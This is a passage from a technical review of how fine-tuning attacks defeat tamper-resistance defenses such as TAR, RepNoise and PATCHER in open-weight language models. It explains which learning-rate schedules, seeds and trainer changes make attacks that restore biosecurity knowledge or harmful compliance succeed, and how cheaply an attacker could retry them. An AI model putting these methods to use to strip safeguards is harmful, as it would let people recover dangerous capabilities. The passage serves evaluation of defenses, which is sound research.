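Original 3 and New 1 differ only in their schedules. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that Original 3 failed, leaving the model's accuracy at about chance. When Qi and colleagues repeated it with different seeds, the results ranged from failure to more than 60%. New 1 recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. It takes 1,000 steps, a fifth of the 5,000 that the 2024 paper claimed TAR could resist, and no more computation than an attack TAR had reportedly withstood.

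New 2 also restored much of the accuracy, although it trained only on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone. An attacker therefore doesn't need the forget set, and the knowledge must still have been in the weights. (Original 4, the LoRA attack, had already largely broken TAR in its developers' own tests.)

Qi and colleagues developed the new schedule by studying how the original attacks failed. In Original 1 and Original 3, the training loss rose sharply within the first few steps. The gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) was also extremely large at the start, plotted on a scale that runs to 2,500. They suspected that these large gradients caused oversized updates that broke the model, and that an attacker could avoid this by starting with smaller steps. With New 1, the spike mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly toward zero.

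### What the schedule changes

The learning rates summed over a stretch of training show roughly how far AdamW can move a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign. With a warm-up of $w$ steps, the sum over the first 30 steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{30} \eta_t = 2\times10^{-5}\sum_{t=1}^{30}\frac{t}{w} = 2\times10^{-5}\times\frac{465}{w}$$

for any warm-up of at least 30 steps. The table compares the three schedules.

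| Schedule | Rate at step 1 | Sum, steps 1–30 | Sum, steps 1–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.0×10⁻⁵ | 6.0×10⁻⁴ | 2.0×10⁻² |
| 30 warm-up steps, then constant | 6.7×10⁻⁷ | 3.1×10⁻⁴ | 2.0×10⁻² |
| 100 warm-up steps, then cosine decay | 2.0×10⁻⁷ | 0.93×10⁻⁴ | 1.0×10⁻² |

New 1 can move a weight less than a third as far as Original 3 can during the first 30 steps, and about half as far over the whole run. More training helps the attacker against RepNoise, and a claim of resistance "up to 5,000 steps" depends on the same being true of TAR. But New 1 was the more dependable attack despite its smaller total, so a developer who tests longer and longer attacks with an abrupt start could miss New 1.

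### Whether exploding gradients explain the failure

Qi and colleagues' explanation fits their curves but is harder to apply to AdamW. AdamW's first update changes each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so a large gradient alone can't make that update oversized.

Later updates are also limited in size. With the usual values of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, and ignoring weight decay, the AdamW formula implies that the update at step 30 can move a weight by at most about 1.3 times the learning rate, whatever the gradients. The limit rises to 1.6 times at step 50 and almost six times by step 1,000. A sudden jump in the gradient could therefore produce an oversized update late in a run, but could barely do so in the first few dozen steps, where the loss spike occurs. If the explanation is right, updates of ordinary size must cause the damage. The rest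 of this argument is inferred from the formulas, and neither group tested it directly.

Ordinary updates do damage where the loss surface curves sharply. If AdamW moves the weights by $-\eta d$, where the entries of $d$ are about plus or minus one, the loss becomes approximately

$$L(\theta - \eta d) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\, g\cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, d^\top H d$$

The middle term is the improvement the attacker wants, and the last term is the harm from overshooting. A first step 100 times smaller gives a hundredth of the improvement but only a ten-thousandth of the harm. Warm-up would therefore help greatly if TAR leaves the model in a sharply curved region, and very little otherwise.

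Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, studied this kind of instability in image classifiers and transformers. For Adam, they found that stability depends on the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest curvature after each weight has been rescaled by Adam's estimate of its gradient size. Training becomes unstable when this quantity exceeds

$$\frac{2+2\beta_1}{\eta\,(1-\beta_1)} = \frac{38}{\eta} \quad \text{for } \beta_1 = 0.9$$

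At a rate of 2×10⁻⁵, the limit on preconditioned sharpness is 1.9 million. On the first step of New 1 it is 190 million, a hundred times higher. Adam's rescaling divides by gradient size, so large gradients by themselves make it more stable. Stability depends on how large the curvature is relative to the gradients. In Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments, the preconditioned sharpness typically started high, and warm-up gave the network time to reach flatter regions before the rate peaked. They trained their networks from random weights, so applying the result to a fine-tuned model with a defense is an extrapolation.

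The gradient norms may also be more of a symptom than a cause. The first gradient is computed on the released weights, before any update, so it can't depend on the schedule if the first batch is the same. Any later gap between the curves must come from the updates. On this reading, the early steps overshoot into a region with very large gradients, which a longer warm-up avoids.

A jump in gradient scale can still slow training long after it ends, because AdamW scales each update using a running average of past squared gradients. If a weight's gradient is 100 times its normal size for the first ten steps and then returns to normal, that average stays inflated, and the update is only about 3% of the learning rate at step 100 and about 13% at step 1,000. An attack that becomes unstable at the start could therefore make little progress for the rest of its run. Kalra and Barkeshli describe such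 failures with Adam, in which the loss hardly improves on its initial value. The long plateau in Tamirisa and colleagues' 1,000-step attack looks similar.

If step size is the problem, a low constant learning rate should defeat TAR without warm-up. The 2025 paper includes this test. The table gives biosecurity accuracy after 500 steps on the forget set, averaged over three runs. The SGDR schedule lowers the rate along a cosine curve, then resets it to the peak.

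| Schedule | Peak 2×10⁻⁶ | Peak 2×10⁻⁵ | Peak 4×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| 30 warm-up steps, then constant | 61% | 25% | 25% |
| SGDR | not tested | 53% | 52% |

With a learning rate ten times lower, attacks that had failed completely achieved near-complete recovery, with or without warm-up. This supports the view that TAR's resistance depends on steps large enough to destabilize training. It also undercuts the narrower claim that TAR resists hundreds of steps, because these attacks ran for only 500.

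Tamirisa and colleagues give another reason for the weakness. The simulated attacks used only the two higher rates, so the defense may not generalize to rates it wasn't trained against. It wouldn't have been trained against a long warm-up either. Both explanations predict the results in the table, and measuring the released model's sharpness would help distinguish between them.

Neither account explains why the other versions of TAR resisted attacks better. Attacks at 2×10⁻⁶ reached only 25 to 30% on the chemical-security and cybersecurity models, compared with 48% and 46% for the undefended model, although these versions had also been trained only against the two higher rates. The weakness to low rates is therefore well established for the biosecurity model but may not be a general property of the method.

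### Warm-up, decay or both

New 1 changed both the warm-up and the later decay, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed. However, cosine decay begins only after step 100, and the learning rate is still at 97% of its peak at step 200, so the decay can't have removed the early loss spike. The longer warm-up is the remaining explanation.

Either change could affect the final accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues list no warm-up for their SGDR attacks, yet these recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, while a 30-step warm-up with a constant rate recovered none. Decay may therefore help an attack recover from a bad start. One plausible reason is that it lowers the rate to values that worked on their own. In New 1, the rate drops below 2×10⁻⁶ at about step 816 and stays there for the remaining 184 steps. The SGDR evidence is limited, though, because an average of 53% over three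 runs could also come from two runs near 67% and one failure at 25%.

Two more attacks would largely separate the effects of warm-up and decay, one with 100 warm-up steps and a constant rate, and one with cosine decay and no warm-up. Each would need several seeds because the original attacks vary so much from run to run, but each run would take no more compute than those already in the table.

A developer could also add gentler attacks to TAR's training. Tamirisa and colleagues had already repaired one weakness this way. Attacks that trained on the forget set and then on the retain set had broken an earlier version, leaving accuracy at 58.7%. After the developers added simulated attacks that combined the two sets, accuracy fell to 29.7%. Long warm-ups are harder to include because a 64-step simulation ends partway through a 100-step warm-up, when the learning rate is only 64% of its peak.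 Longer simulated attacks would require more compute, and the attacker could still choose a schedule that the developer had not simulated.

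## Random seeds and training code

Attacks on RepNoise and TAR often give different results when repeated with the same settings. Changing only the order of the training examples can turn a failed attack into a successful one, so comparing two settings with one run each reveals little about their effects.

### How much identical runs differ

Results vary between runs even when the model has no special defense. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two ordinary models on harmless instruction data, with five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They sent each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

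Part of that gap comes from the test itself, because the models generated text partly at random and the same model can score differently when tested twice. Fraser and colleagues measured this by testing a single model five times. They also tested all the models with random word choice switched off, so any remaining difference had to come from training. Both random word choice and training contributed to the spread in scores.

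Suppose that single runs of an attack have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If an evaluator runs each of two settings $n$ times and compares the averages, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

If results vary across seeds with standard deviation σ, the difference between two settings' mean results has a standard error of about 1.4σ with one run per setting and 0.63σ with five. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously once it exceeds twice its standard error. For some defended models, σ is so large that few published comparisons would meet this threshold.

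### RepNoise with shuffled data

Rosati and colleagues attacked RepNoise with code that read the training examples in a fixed order and always chose the most likely next word when the model answered, so repeating an attack gave the same score every time. Qi and colleagues used the released model with the original code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled. They ran each of the six attacks from the main test with five seeds.

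The original code reproduced the published scores when shuffling was off, and those scores fell within the range of the new ones. But at learning rates of 6×10⁻⁵ and 8×10⁻⁵, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The published scores were accurate for one order of the data, which happened to favor the defense.

Rosati and colleagues had already found that the seed mattered. An appendix to their paper gives these harmfulness scores for three seeds:

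| Attack | Seed 7 | Seed 17 | Seed 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 8×10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| 8×10⁻⁵, 10,000 examples | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The main results all use seed 42, the only one of the three seeds with which the defense held every time. The researchers write that they picked this seed at random and did not optimize it, and that they left averages over seeds out of the main results because the method was so sensitive. However, seed 42 was their default while they searched for good defense settings, so those settings may suit that seed better than others.

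The paper's account of seed 17 is inconsistent. The text describes the defense as holding against attacks with 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 8×10⁻⁵, even for three epochs, but the table gives 0.77 after a single epoch. The three-epoch result is therefore weak evidence that RepNoise can withstand long attacks.

Every score in the table is either below 0.14 or above 0.74. This gap is too large to be measurement error, because each score is an average over 300 test questions, with a standard error of about 0.02 or less. As the attack gets stronger from top to bottom, it succeeds with zero, then one, then two of the three seeds. Three seeds are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern suggests that a stronger attack mainly raises the chance of success rather than the score of every run. Averaging over seeds would hide this, because the mean of the last row, 0.54, is far from all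 three of its scores.

The table and the later re-test may also measure different sources of randomness. If the attack code had no randomness, the seed probably affected the training of the defense, which draws new Gaussian noise at every step. A developer can handle that variation by training several defended models and releasing the most resistant one. The re-test attacked a single released model, so all of its variation came from the attack, whose seed the developer cannot control.

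A newer comparison shows that a single seed can reverse the ranking of two defenses. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared RepNoise with their own defense, BECON, which aims to flatten the loss on harmful data around the released weights so that each attack step makes little progress. They attacked Llama-2-7B using LoRA and measured the percentage of answers that an automated judge flagged as harmful. With the first seed, RepNoise looked clearly better in two of the attacks, so they repeated those attacks with two more seeds.

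| Attack | Defense | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 5×10⁻⁵ | RepNoise | 9.6% | 46.2% | 42.2% | 32.7% |
| Learning rate 5×10⁻⁵ | BECON | 34.3% | 33.1% | 32.9% | 33.4% |
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.7% | 44.4% | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.5% | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.6% |

BECON did better with both new seeds in both attacks. On average, the two defenses were about equal in the first attack, and BECON did better in the second. BECON's results varied by only a few points, so defended models do not always differ widely between seeds. Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether the seed changed the defense training, the attack or both.

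The repeats also change the apparent effect of the learning rate. In the single-seed sweep, RepNoise scored 13.0% at 10⁻⁵, 9.6% at 5×10⁻⁵ and 54.5% at 10⁻⁴, so the defense appeared to hold at 5×10⁻⁵ and then fail abruptly. With the other two seeds, it had already largely failed at 5×10⁻⁵.

### An apparent effect of batch size

TAR's developers intended to shuffle their attack data, but Qi and colleagues found that a later step in the code could put the examples back in a fixed order or replace the user's seed with a default. To avoid this, they shuffled the data before that step. They then ran three of the original attacks on TAR's biosecurity model with five seeds each, still using the developers' training code.

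The model scored about 25% on the WMDP biosecurity questions before any attack and above 60% after the best run of each attack. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported scores of about 25% after two of these attacks, Original 1 and Original 3, and about 45% after Original 2.

Original 1 and Original 2 differ only in batch size (32 and 64), and the reported result for Original 2 is about 20 points higher. Repeated runs of Original 1 alone vary by at least 35 points, from its reported 25% to more than 60%. Single runs of the two attacks could easily have come out in the opposite order, so the reported gap may not be an effect of batch size.

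Suppose, for illustration, that half of all runs end at 25% and half at 62%. The standard deviation of a single run would then be 18.5 points, and the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 26 points, more than the reported gap. An evaluator would need seven runs at each batch size before a 20-point difference between the averages reached twice its standard deviation. The repeats don't rule out an effect of batch size, but the original figures aren't good evidence for one.

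### A different trainer

Qi and colleagues also repeated the attacks with different training code. They replaced the training loops that the RepNoise and TAR developers had each written with the standard fine-tuning trainer from Hugging Face, a company whose open-source software is widely used to train models. With this trainer, the attacks on RepNoise succeeded more consistently and left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also became more stable and generally more successful.

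The paper attributes the difference on RepNoise to the trainer alone in its main text, but its appendix lists two other changes. One corrected an error in the loss, and the other changed how the model generated its answers during testing.

The error concerns which tokens count toward the loss. A training example contains a question, an answer and often padding, which is filler that brings all examples in a batch to the same length. The software skips a token only if the code gives it a special label, and the RepNoise code did not do this for the question or the padding. If $n_q$, $n_a$ and $n_p$ are the numbers of question, answer and padding tokens, and $L_q$, $L_a$ and $L_p$ are the average losses on them, the attack was minimizing

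$$L = \frac{n_q L_q + n_a L_a + n_p L_p}{n_q+n_a+n_p}$$

The attacker only needs to lower $L_a$, the loss on the answer tokens. With 20 question tokens, 60 answer tokens and 120 padding tokens, the answer would account for 30% of the loss if every token counted equally. The corrected code computed the loss on the answer tokens alone.

This error probably weakened the original attacks, but the 30% figure may overstate the effect. Adam largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient, so reducing the answer's share of the loss would not by itself slow training much. The question and padding terms would instead weaken the attack by moving the model's weights in other directions. The model probably learns to predict padding within a few steps, after which the padding term would have little effect.

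A less likely explanation is that the original tests always took the most likely next word, while the new ones sampled words at random. Rosati and colleagues had compared similar ways of choosing words after three attacks on RepNoise, and the scores differed by at most 0.02. All three attacks had failed, so this evidence is indirect, but it gives no sign that sampling could raise a score from near 0.1 to above 0.7. No experiment tested the corrected loss and the new trainer separately, so their individual effects on RepNoise are unknown.

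The comparison for TAR is cleaner. Its attack data are plain text rather than questions and answers, and Qi and colleagues kept the original rule of computing the loss on every token except padding. The improvement must therefore have another cause, possibly a difference in how the two trainers apply the updates or the learning-rate schedule.

Gradient clipping is one possible explanation. By default, the Hugging Face trainer scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds 1, and attacks on TAR can begin with gradients far above that. Without clipping, these gradients would inflate AdamW's running average of squared gradients and slow learning for the rest of the run. This is a conjecture, but an evaluator could test it by running the same attack with and without clipping.

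Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test examples in the RepNoise code appeared in the data used for the defense and the attacks, so an attacked model might have scored highly by repeating memorized answers. They built new attack and test sets with no overlap and repeated the attacks using the Hugging Face trainer, with 1,000 and 4,986 examples. There was still no significant difference between the defended and undefended models, so memorization can't account for the defense's failure.

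### Lucky attackers and reliable attacks

An attacker who can retry doesn't need an attack that works every time. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a defense stops 70% of individual attacks, each run succeeds with probability $p = 0.3$. An attacker who makes five independent runs would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83$, so the defense would stop only 17% of such attackers.

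The extra runs are cheap for a model of this size. At $p = 0.3$, the attacker needs 3.3 runs on average. Based on Rosati and colleagues' figures for 10,000 examples, these would take about an hour and a half and cost two Canadian dollars. At $p = 0.05$, the average is 20 runs, which would take less than nine hours and cost about 12 dollars. The attacker also has to recognize the successful run, but can do so by checking whether each model still refuses a few harmful requests and by testing it on the WMDP questions, which are public.

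Qi and colleagues recommend that evaluators repeat each attack with several seeds and report the worst result for the defense, because the developer can't control which seed an attacker uses. Five seeds will usually expose a weakness like the one in the example, but they can easily miss a rarer one. If all five runs fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success probability is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/5} = 0.45$$

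Bringing that limit below 0.05 would take 59 failures in a row.

However, the worst result is a poor way to compare attacks, because it tends to rise with the number of runs and doesn't reflect how often an attack works. Original 3 and New 1 differ only in their schedules, and they would look about equally strong if compared by worst result alone, although only New 1 succeeded every time.

A few runs give only a rough estimate of an attack's reliability. An attack with a 50% success rate has a 3% chance of succeeding in all five of five runs, and one with a 70% success rate has a 17% chance. The new schedule's smoother training curves are therefore part of the case for it.

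An attack's reliability matters more when each attempt takes more time and compute. If one run took a week on a large cluster, an attack with a 30% success rate would need more than three weeks on average, while an attack that always succeeded would need only one week. An evaluator can cover both attacks that are easy to repeat and those that are not by reporting the number of runs and successes alongside the worst result.

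## Number of steps and batch size

Developers usually state the strength of a defense as the number of fine-tuning steps it resists. For example, Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed that TAR resists 5,000 steps. This measure is imprecise because a step can process one short question and answer or 64 long passages, and the learning rate determines how far each step moves the weights.

### What a step count leaves out

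Suppose an attacker has $N$ examples, with an average length of $\ell$ tokens, and trains at batch size $b$. After $s$ steps, the model has processed

$$\text{examples} = bs \qquad \text{distinct examples} = \min(bs, N) \qquad \text{tokens} = bs\ell$$

The first quantity includes repeats. By a common rule of thumb, full-parameter training of a model with $P$ parameters takes about $6P$ operations per token, so compute also depends on model size. Qi and colleagues' six attacks on TAR all ran for 1,000 steps on the same model, yet the largest used almost six times as much compute as the smallest.

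Attacks with the same number of steps can use very different amounts of data. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests the PATCHER defense against 2,000-step attacks that train on 200 harmful examples and 800 grade-school math problems. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000-step attacks that trained on biology texts. The table compares the PATCHER attack with the first 2,000 steps of the biology attack.

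| | Attack on PATCHER | Attack in *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Batch size | 4 | 16 |
| Examples processed | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| Of these, on the harmful subject | 1,600 | 32,000 |
| Distinct examples on the harmful subject | 200 | 32,000 |

For the same number of steps, one attack uses 160 times as many distinct harmful examples as the other. Its examples are long, at about 1,900 tokens each.

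Whether the number of steps or the number of distinct examples matters more probably depends on what the defense did to the model. A model that still has the dangerous knowledge only needs to learn to use it, and a few examples repeated many times may be enough. A model that never had the knowledge must get it from the attack data, so repeating a small file won't help much. Extra steps take computer time, while extra distinct examples may require an expert to write them.

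### Six defenses under a longer attack

Zloczower and colleagues tested how defenses hold up as an attack continues. They applied six to each of four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters: Zephyr-7B-β, Qwen3-8B, and the chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3.1. Two of the six, CTRAP and SDD, are self-destruction defenses. The other four try to keep the model from becoming harmful:

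- Vaccine trains the model to refuse while disturbing its activations.
- VAA disturbs the weights instead, and gives more attention to the refusals that a trial attack makes the model forget.
- SAM-unlearning makes harmful answers unlikely, both at the released weights and at weights close to them.
- Booster simulates one harmful training step and penalizes the progress it makes.

Zloczower and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps at batch size 8. They ran this attack at peak learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 3×10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and saved 21 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint, they measured harmfulness on 1,000 held-out requests and general ability on 600 multiple-choice questions. They tested six defenses on four models at all three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked each undefended model in the same way.

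Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs. The mean increase was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so the defenses made almost no difference. The attack did not always reduce the model's ability. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of Llama-2 with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its accuracy on the ability questions rose from 45% to 54%.

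The clearest exception is VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the defended model's starting accuracy was only 42.5%, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. In other runs the attack damaged the model. Qwen3 with VAA peaked at a harmfulness of 0.363 and fell back to 0.241, and its accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%. Zephyr with CTRAP also lost some ability, though much less. The count of 72 out of 72 therefore includes runs in which the attacker gained little or nothing useful.

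All runs used the same seed, dataset and training objective. Using one seed matters little for a result that went in the same direction 72 times, but it matters more for the exception, VAA on Zephyr, because its three runs shared one data order. Zloczower and colleagues also used the ability questions to choose settings for four of the defenses. They adapted SAM-unlearning, originally a method for removing biosecurity knowledge, to protect refusals, so its failure is weak evidence about the original method.

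The experiment is also a weaker test of long training than its step count suggests, because the cosine schedule has already made the learning rate low by the start of the third epoch. The first epoch contributes 54% of the learning rate summed over all steps, the second 39%, and the third only 7%, despite lasting 1,125 steps. The early checkpoints can't show how few steps an attacker would need, because 15 of the 21 checkpoints fall within the warm-up. By step 104, the model has had the equivalent of about 16 steps at the full rate, whereas a separate attack planned for 104 steps, with a proportionate warm-up and decay, would have had about 52.

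### Does every defense assume a limited attacker?

Zloczower and colleagues predicted this erosion from the way developers build defenses. They sort fifteen defenses by their training objectives into four templates, each of which represents the future attacker in a limited way. Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning belong to a group that protects the model against disturbances $\delta$ from a limited set $\Delta$:

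$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ability}}(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well. Nothing in the objective concerns weights outside the region that $\Delta$ covers. TAR, Booster and CTRAP instead simulate an attack and penalize an undesirable result:

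$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{simulated attack on } \theta$$

The simulation runs for a fixed number of steps, one in Booster and CTRAP and 64 in TAR. RepNoise removes structure from the activations that harmful text produces, but later training can build new structure. SEAM and SDD link harmful learning to a loss of ability, but an attacker's updates can weaken that link. The defense's objective no longer applies after release, so enough training should take any of these models beyond the conditions its developers prepared for.

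The argument correctly identifies what the objectives leave out, but a defense may still protect against attacks its objective doesn't cover. A model trained to withstand small disturbances may also withstand larger ones, just as a model trained on some questions can answer others. In its general form, though, the conclusion is hard to dispute. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can only increase the effort an attack takes. For a developer, the important question is how much effort the defense adds.

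That is hard to tell from the 72 runs. If each defense protected a region that the attack eventually left, harmfulness should rise later than in the undefended model. In most of the defended runs, it rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training tokens as in the undefended model. Either the protected regions were very small or the defenses never worked against this attack. It would help to know how far the weights had moved when harmfulness began to rise, especially compared with the size of the perturbations used in defense training, but Zloczower and colleagues don't report that distance. Their results also varied widely within one template, since VAA resisted the attack on Zephyr while every defense failed on Llama-3.1.

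A better test would change the limit. If the argument is right, a defense trained against longer simulated attacks should withstand longer attacks.

### Training against longer attacks

PATCHER makes long simulations affordable by reusing them. TAR runs a new 64-step attack for every update of the defended model. PATCHER runs one 300-step attack, records the total change in the weights as an attack vector $\delta$, and uses that vector for the next 1,000 updates. During those updates the model learns to refuse both with and without the vector added to its weights:

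$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(\theta+\delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(\theta)$$

PATCHER then attacks the updated model to obtain a new vector. Fifteen rounds of this take 4,500 attack steps, whereas running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million. In total, PATCHER takes about 2.25 times as long as ordinary refusal training.

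The paper gives a theoretical reason for lengthening the simulation. Like TAR, PATCHER uses an approximate gradient that ignores how a change in the starting weights would alter the attack. If $T_{\text{train}}$ is the number of simulated steps and $T_{\text{test}}$ the number in the real attack, the relative error of this gradient is at most about

$$\eta\,\big[\,M_-\,T_{\text{test}} + M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\,\big]$$

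for small learning rates $\eta$. $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how sharply the harmful and safe losses curve, and $G$ limits the ratio of their gradients. Closing the gap between $T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ removes the second term. The first term remains and grows with every step the attacker adds, so the formula gives no reason to expect protection against attacks of any length.

In the experiments, simulations of up to 50 steps gave no robust defense. Protection improved quickly between 50 and 300 steps and then leveled off. The formula can hardly explain such a large change, because the gap between the simulation and a 2,000-step attack shrinks by only 13%, from 1,950 steps to 1,700. The formula is also an upper limit derived for plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW. A simpler possibility is that 50 small steps barely weaken the model's refusals, which leaves the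 defense little to correct.

The main tests used full-parameter fine-tuning on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. An automated judge, Qwen3-Max, rated the answers to three sets of harmful requests, and only answers with the top score counted as harmful. After the attack, an average of 20.9% of answers across the three sets were harmful with PATCHER, compared with 51.1% with ordinary refusal training. Further tests changed one attack setting at a time.

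| Attack | Refusal training only | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (learning rate 10⁻⁵, batch size 4) | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Learning rate 2×10⁻⁵ | 57.3% | 44.7% |
| Learning rate 5×10⁻⁵ | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁴ | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| Batch size 8 | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| Batch size 16 | 31.9% | 19.7% |
| Cosine schedule | 39.8% | 28.0% |
| Short warm-up, then constant | 38.9% | 23.9% |
| RMSProp optimizer | 55.7% | 44.9% |
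| Muon optimizer | 7.1% | 4.0% |

The standard results are averages over five seeds, but the others have no measure of spread, so small differences among them mean little. The learning rate has a large effect. Doubling it more than doubles the PATCHER model's share of harmful answers, and at 5×10⁻⁵ the model complies with almost two thirds of the requests. The simulated attacks all used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and the developers suggest adding simulations with other learning rates and optimizers.

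These results partly support the argument about limited attackers. If attack strength is measured as learning rate multiplied by number of steps, the simulated attack has a strength of 0.003 and the standard test 0.02. PATCHER therefore gives considerable protection against an attack nearly seven times as strong as the simulated one it trained against, but it loses most of its advantage over refusal training when the attack is 13 times as strong as the simulated one.

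More steps on the same data did less damage than a higher learning rate. PATCHER's advantage stayed about the same when the attack ran for more steps without new examples, but the defense gradually weakened as the attacker got more examples. Its developers suggest that larger datasets make the training path noisier and so less like the simulated attacks. Another explanation is that the model soon fits a small dataset, after which the gradients shrink or change sign and extra steps no longer move the weights much farther. In either case, a defense that withstands many passes over a small dataset may not withstand the same number of steps on a large one.

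PATCHER's advantage also depends heavily on the judge. In an appendix, four other language models rated the answers from the standard attack. PATCHER still did best under every judge, but its average was between 10.2% and 16.9%, compared with 13.5% to 21.6% for refusal training. That is a reduction of about a quarter, compared with 59% under the original judge. A human rater agreed only moderately with the original judge, confirming as harmful between 74% and 81% of the answers that the judge had rated harmful. Simulating longer attacks probably helps, but it is uncertain by how much.

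PATCHER's results were also weaker with other data and a larger model. After an attack with examples from another harmful dataset, Toxic-DPO, the PATCHER model gave harmful answers to 71.4% of the requests in one of the three sets, compared with 76.1% for refusal training. On the same set, the larger Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 56.4% of requests with PATCHER after the standard attack, compared with 90.7% with refusal training.

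### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues avoided having to simulate an attacker by removing the dangerous knowledge from the training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list of specialized biology terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Their weaker filter used the same rule in the main stage, but in the final stage it restored flagged documents that a small classifier labeled harmless.

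Their attack trained on the WMDP biosecurity texts for two epochs (10,000 steps at batch size 16, or 305 million tokens). They ran it on each model twice with full-parameter fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The filtered models resisted it better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore biosecurity knowledge in the filtered models. This fits the idea that the filtered models lacked the knowledge rather than suppressing it.

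However, the attacker had only about nine percentage points to regain. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 WMDP questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered ones about 34%, while guessing gives 25%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by comparison, scored about 70% on the full set of questions before TAR's developers removed its knowledge. The attacks also used a single learning rate, 2×10⁻⁵. In a related experiment on filtered models that had also trained on false biology texts, O'Brien and colleagues found that warm-up made attacks more stable and slightly more successful. Resistance to 10,000 steps at one learning rate is strong evidence about long attacks, but much weaker evidence about the best attack of that length.

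A simpler attack also worked on the filtered models, which could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking blocked this attack, but no defense withstood it when it was combined with fine-tuning.

Filtering training data does not seem to protect refusals either. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After 1,218 steps on 3,900 examples, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other. The researchers suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not tendencies such as complying with any request. A model can pick up a tendency from many kinds of text, and an attacker can teach it with few examples.

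O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps large, because anyone who can run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost around $100 at $3 per processor-hour. They expect data to be the harder obstacle, because the WMDP texts and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Their defense is therefore best described by how much distinct expert text an attacker would need, but no experiment has yet measured how recovery depends on that amount.

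### Claimed and confirmed step counts

According to the review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best defenses withstand several hundred fine-tuning steps in outside tests, not the thousands often claimed. Casper (2025) gave a lower estimate in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, putting the limit of current techniques at "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps, and said that curating the training data improves resistance about tenfold. These estimates come from overlapping groups of researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They also don't specify the learning rate, batch size or amount of data, and they aren't based on a standard attack.

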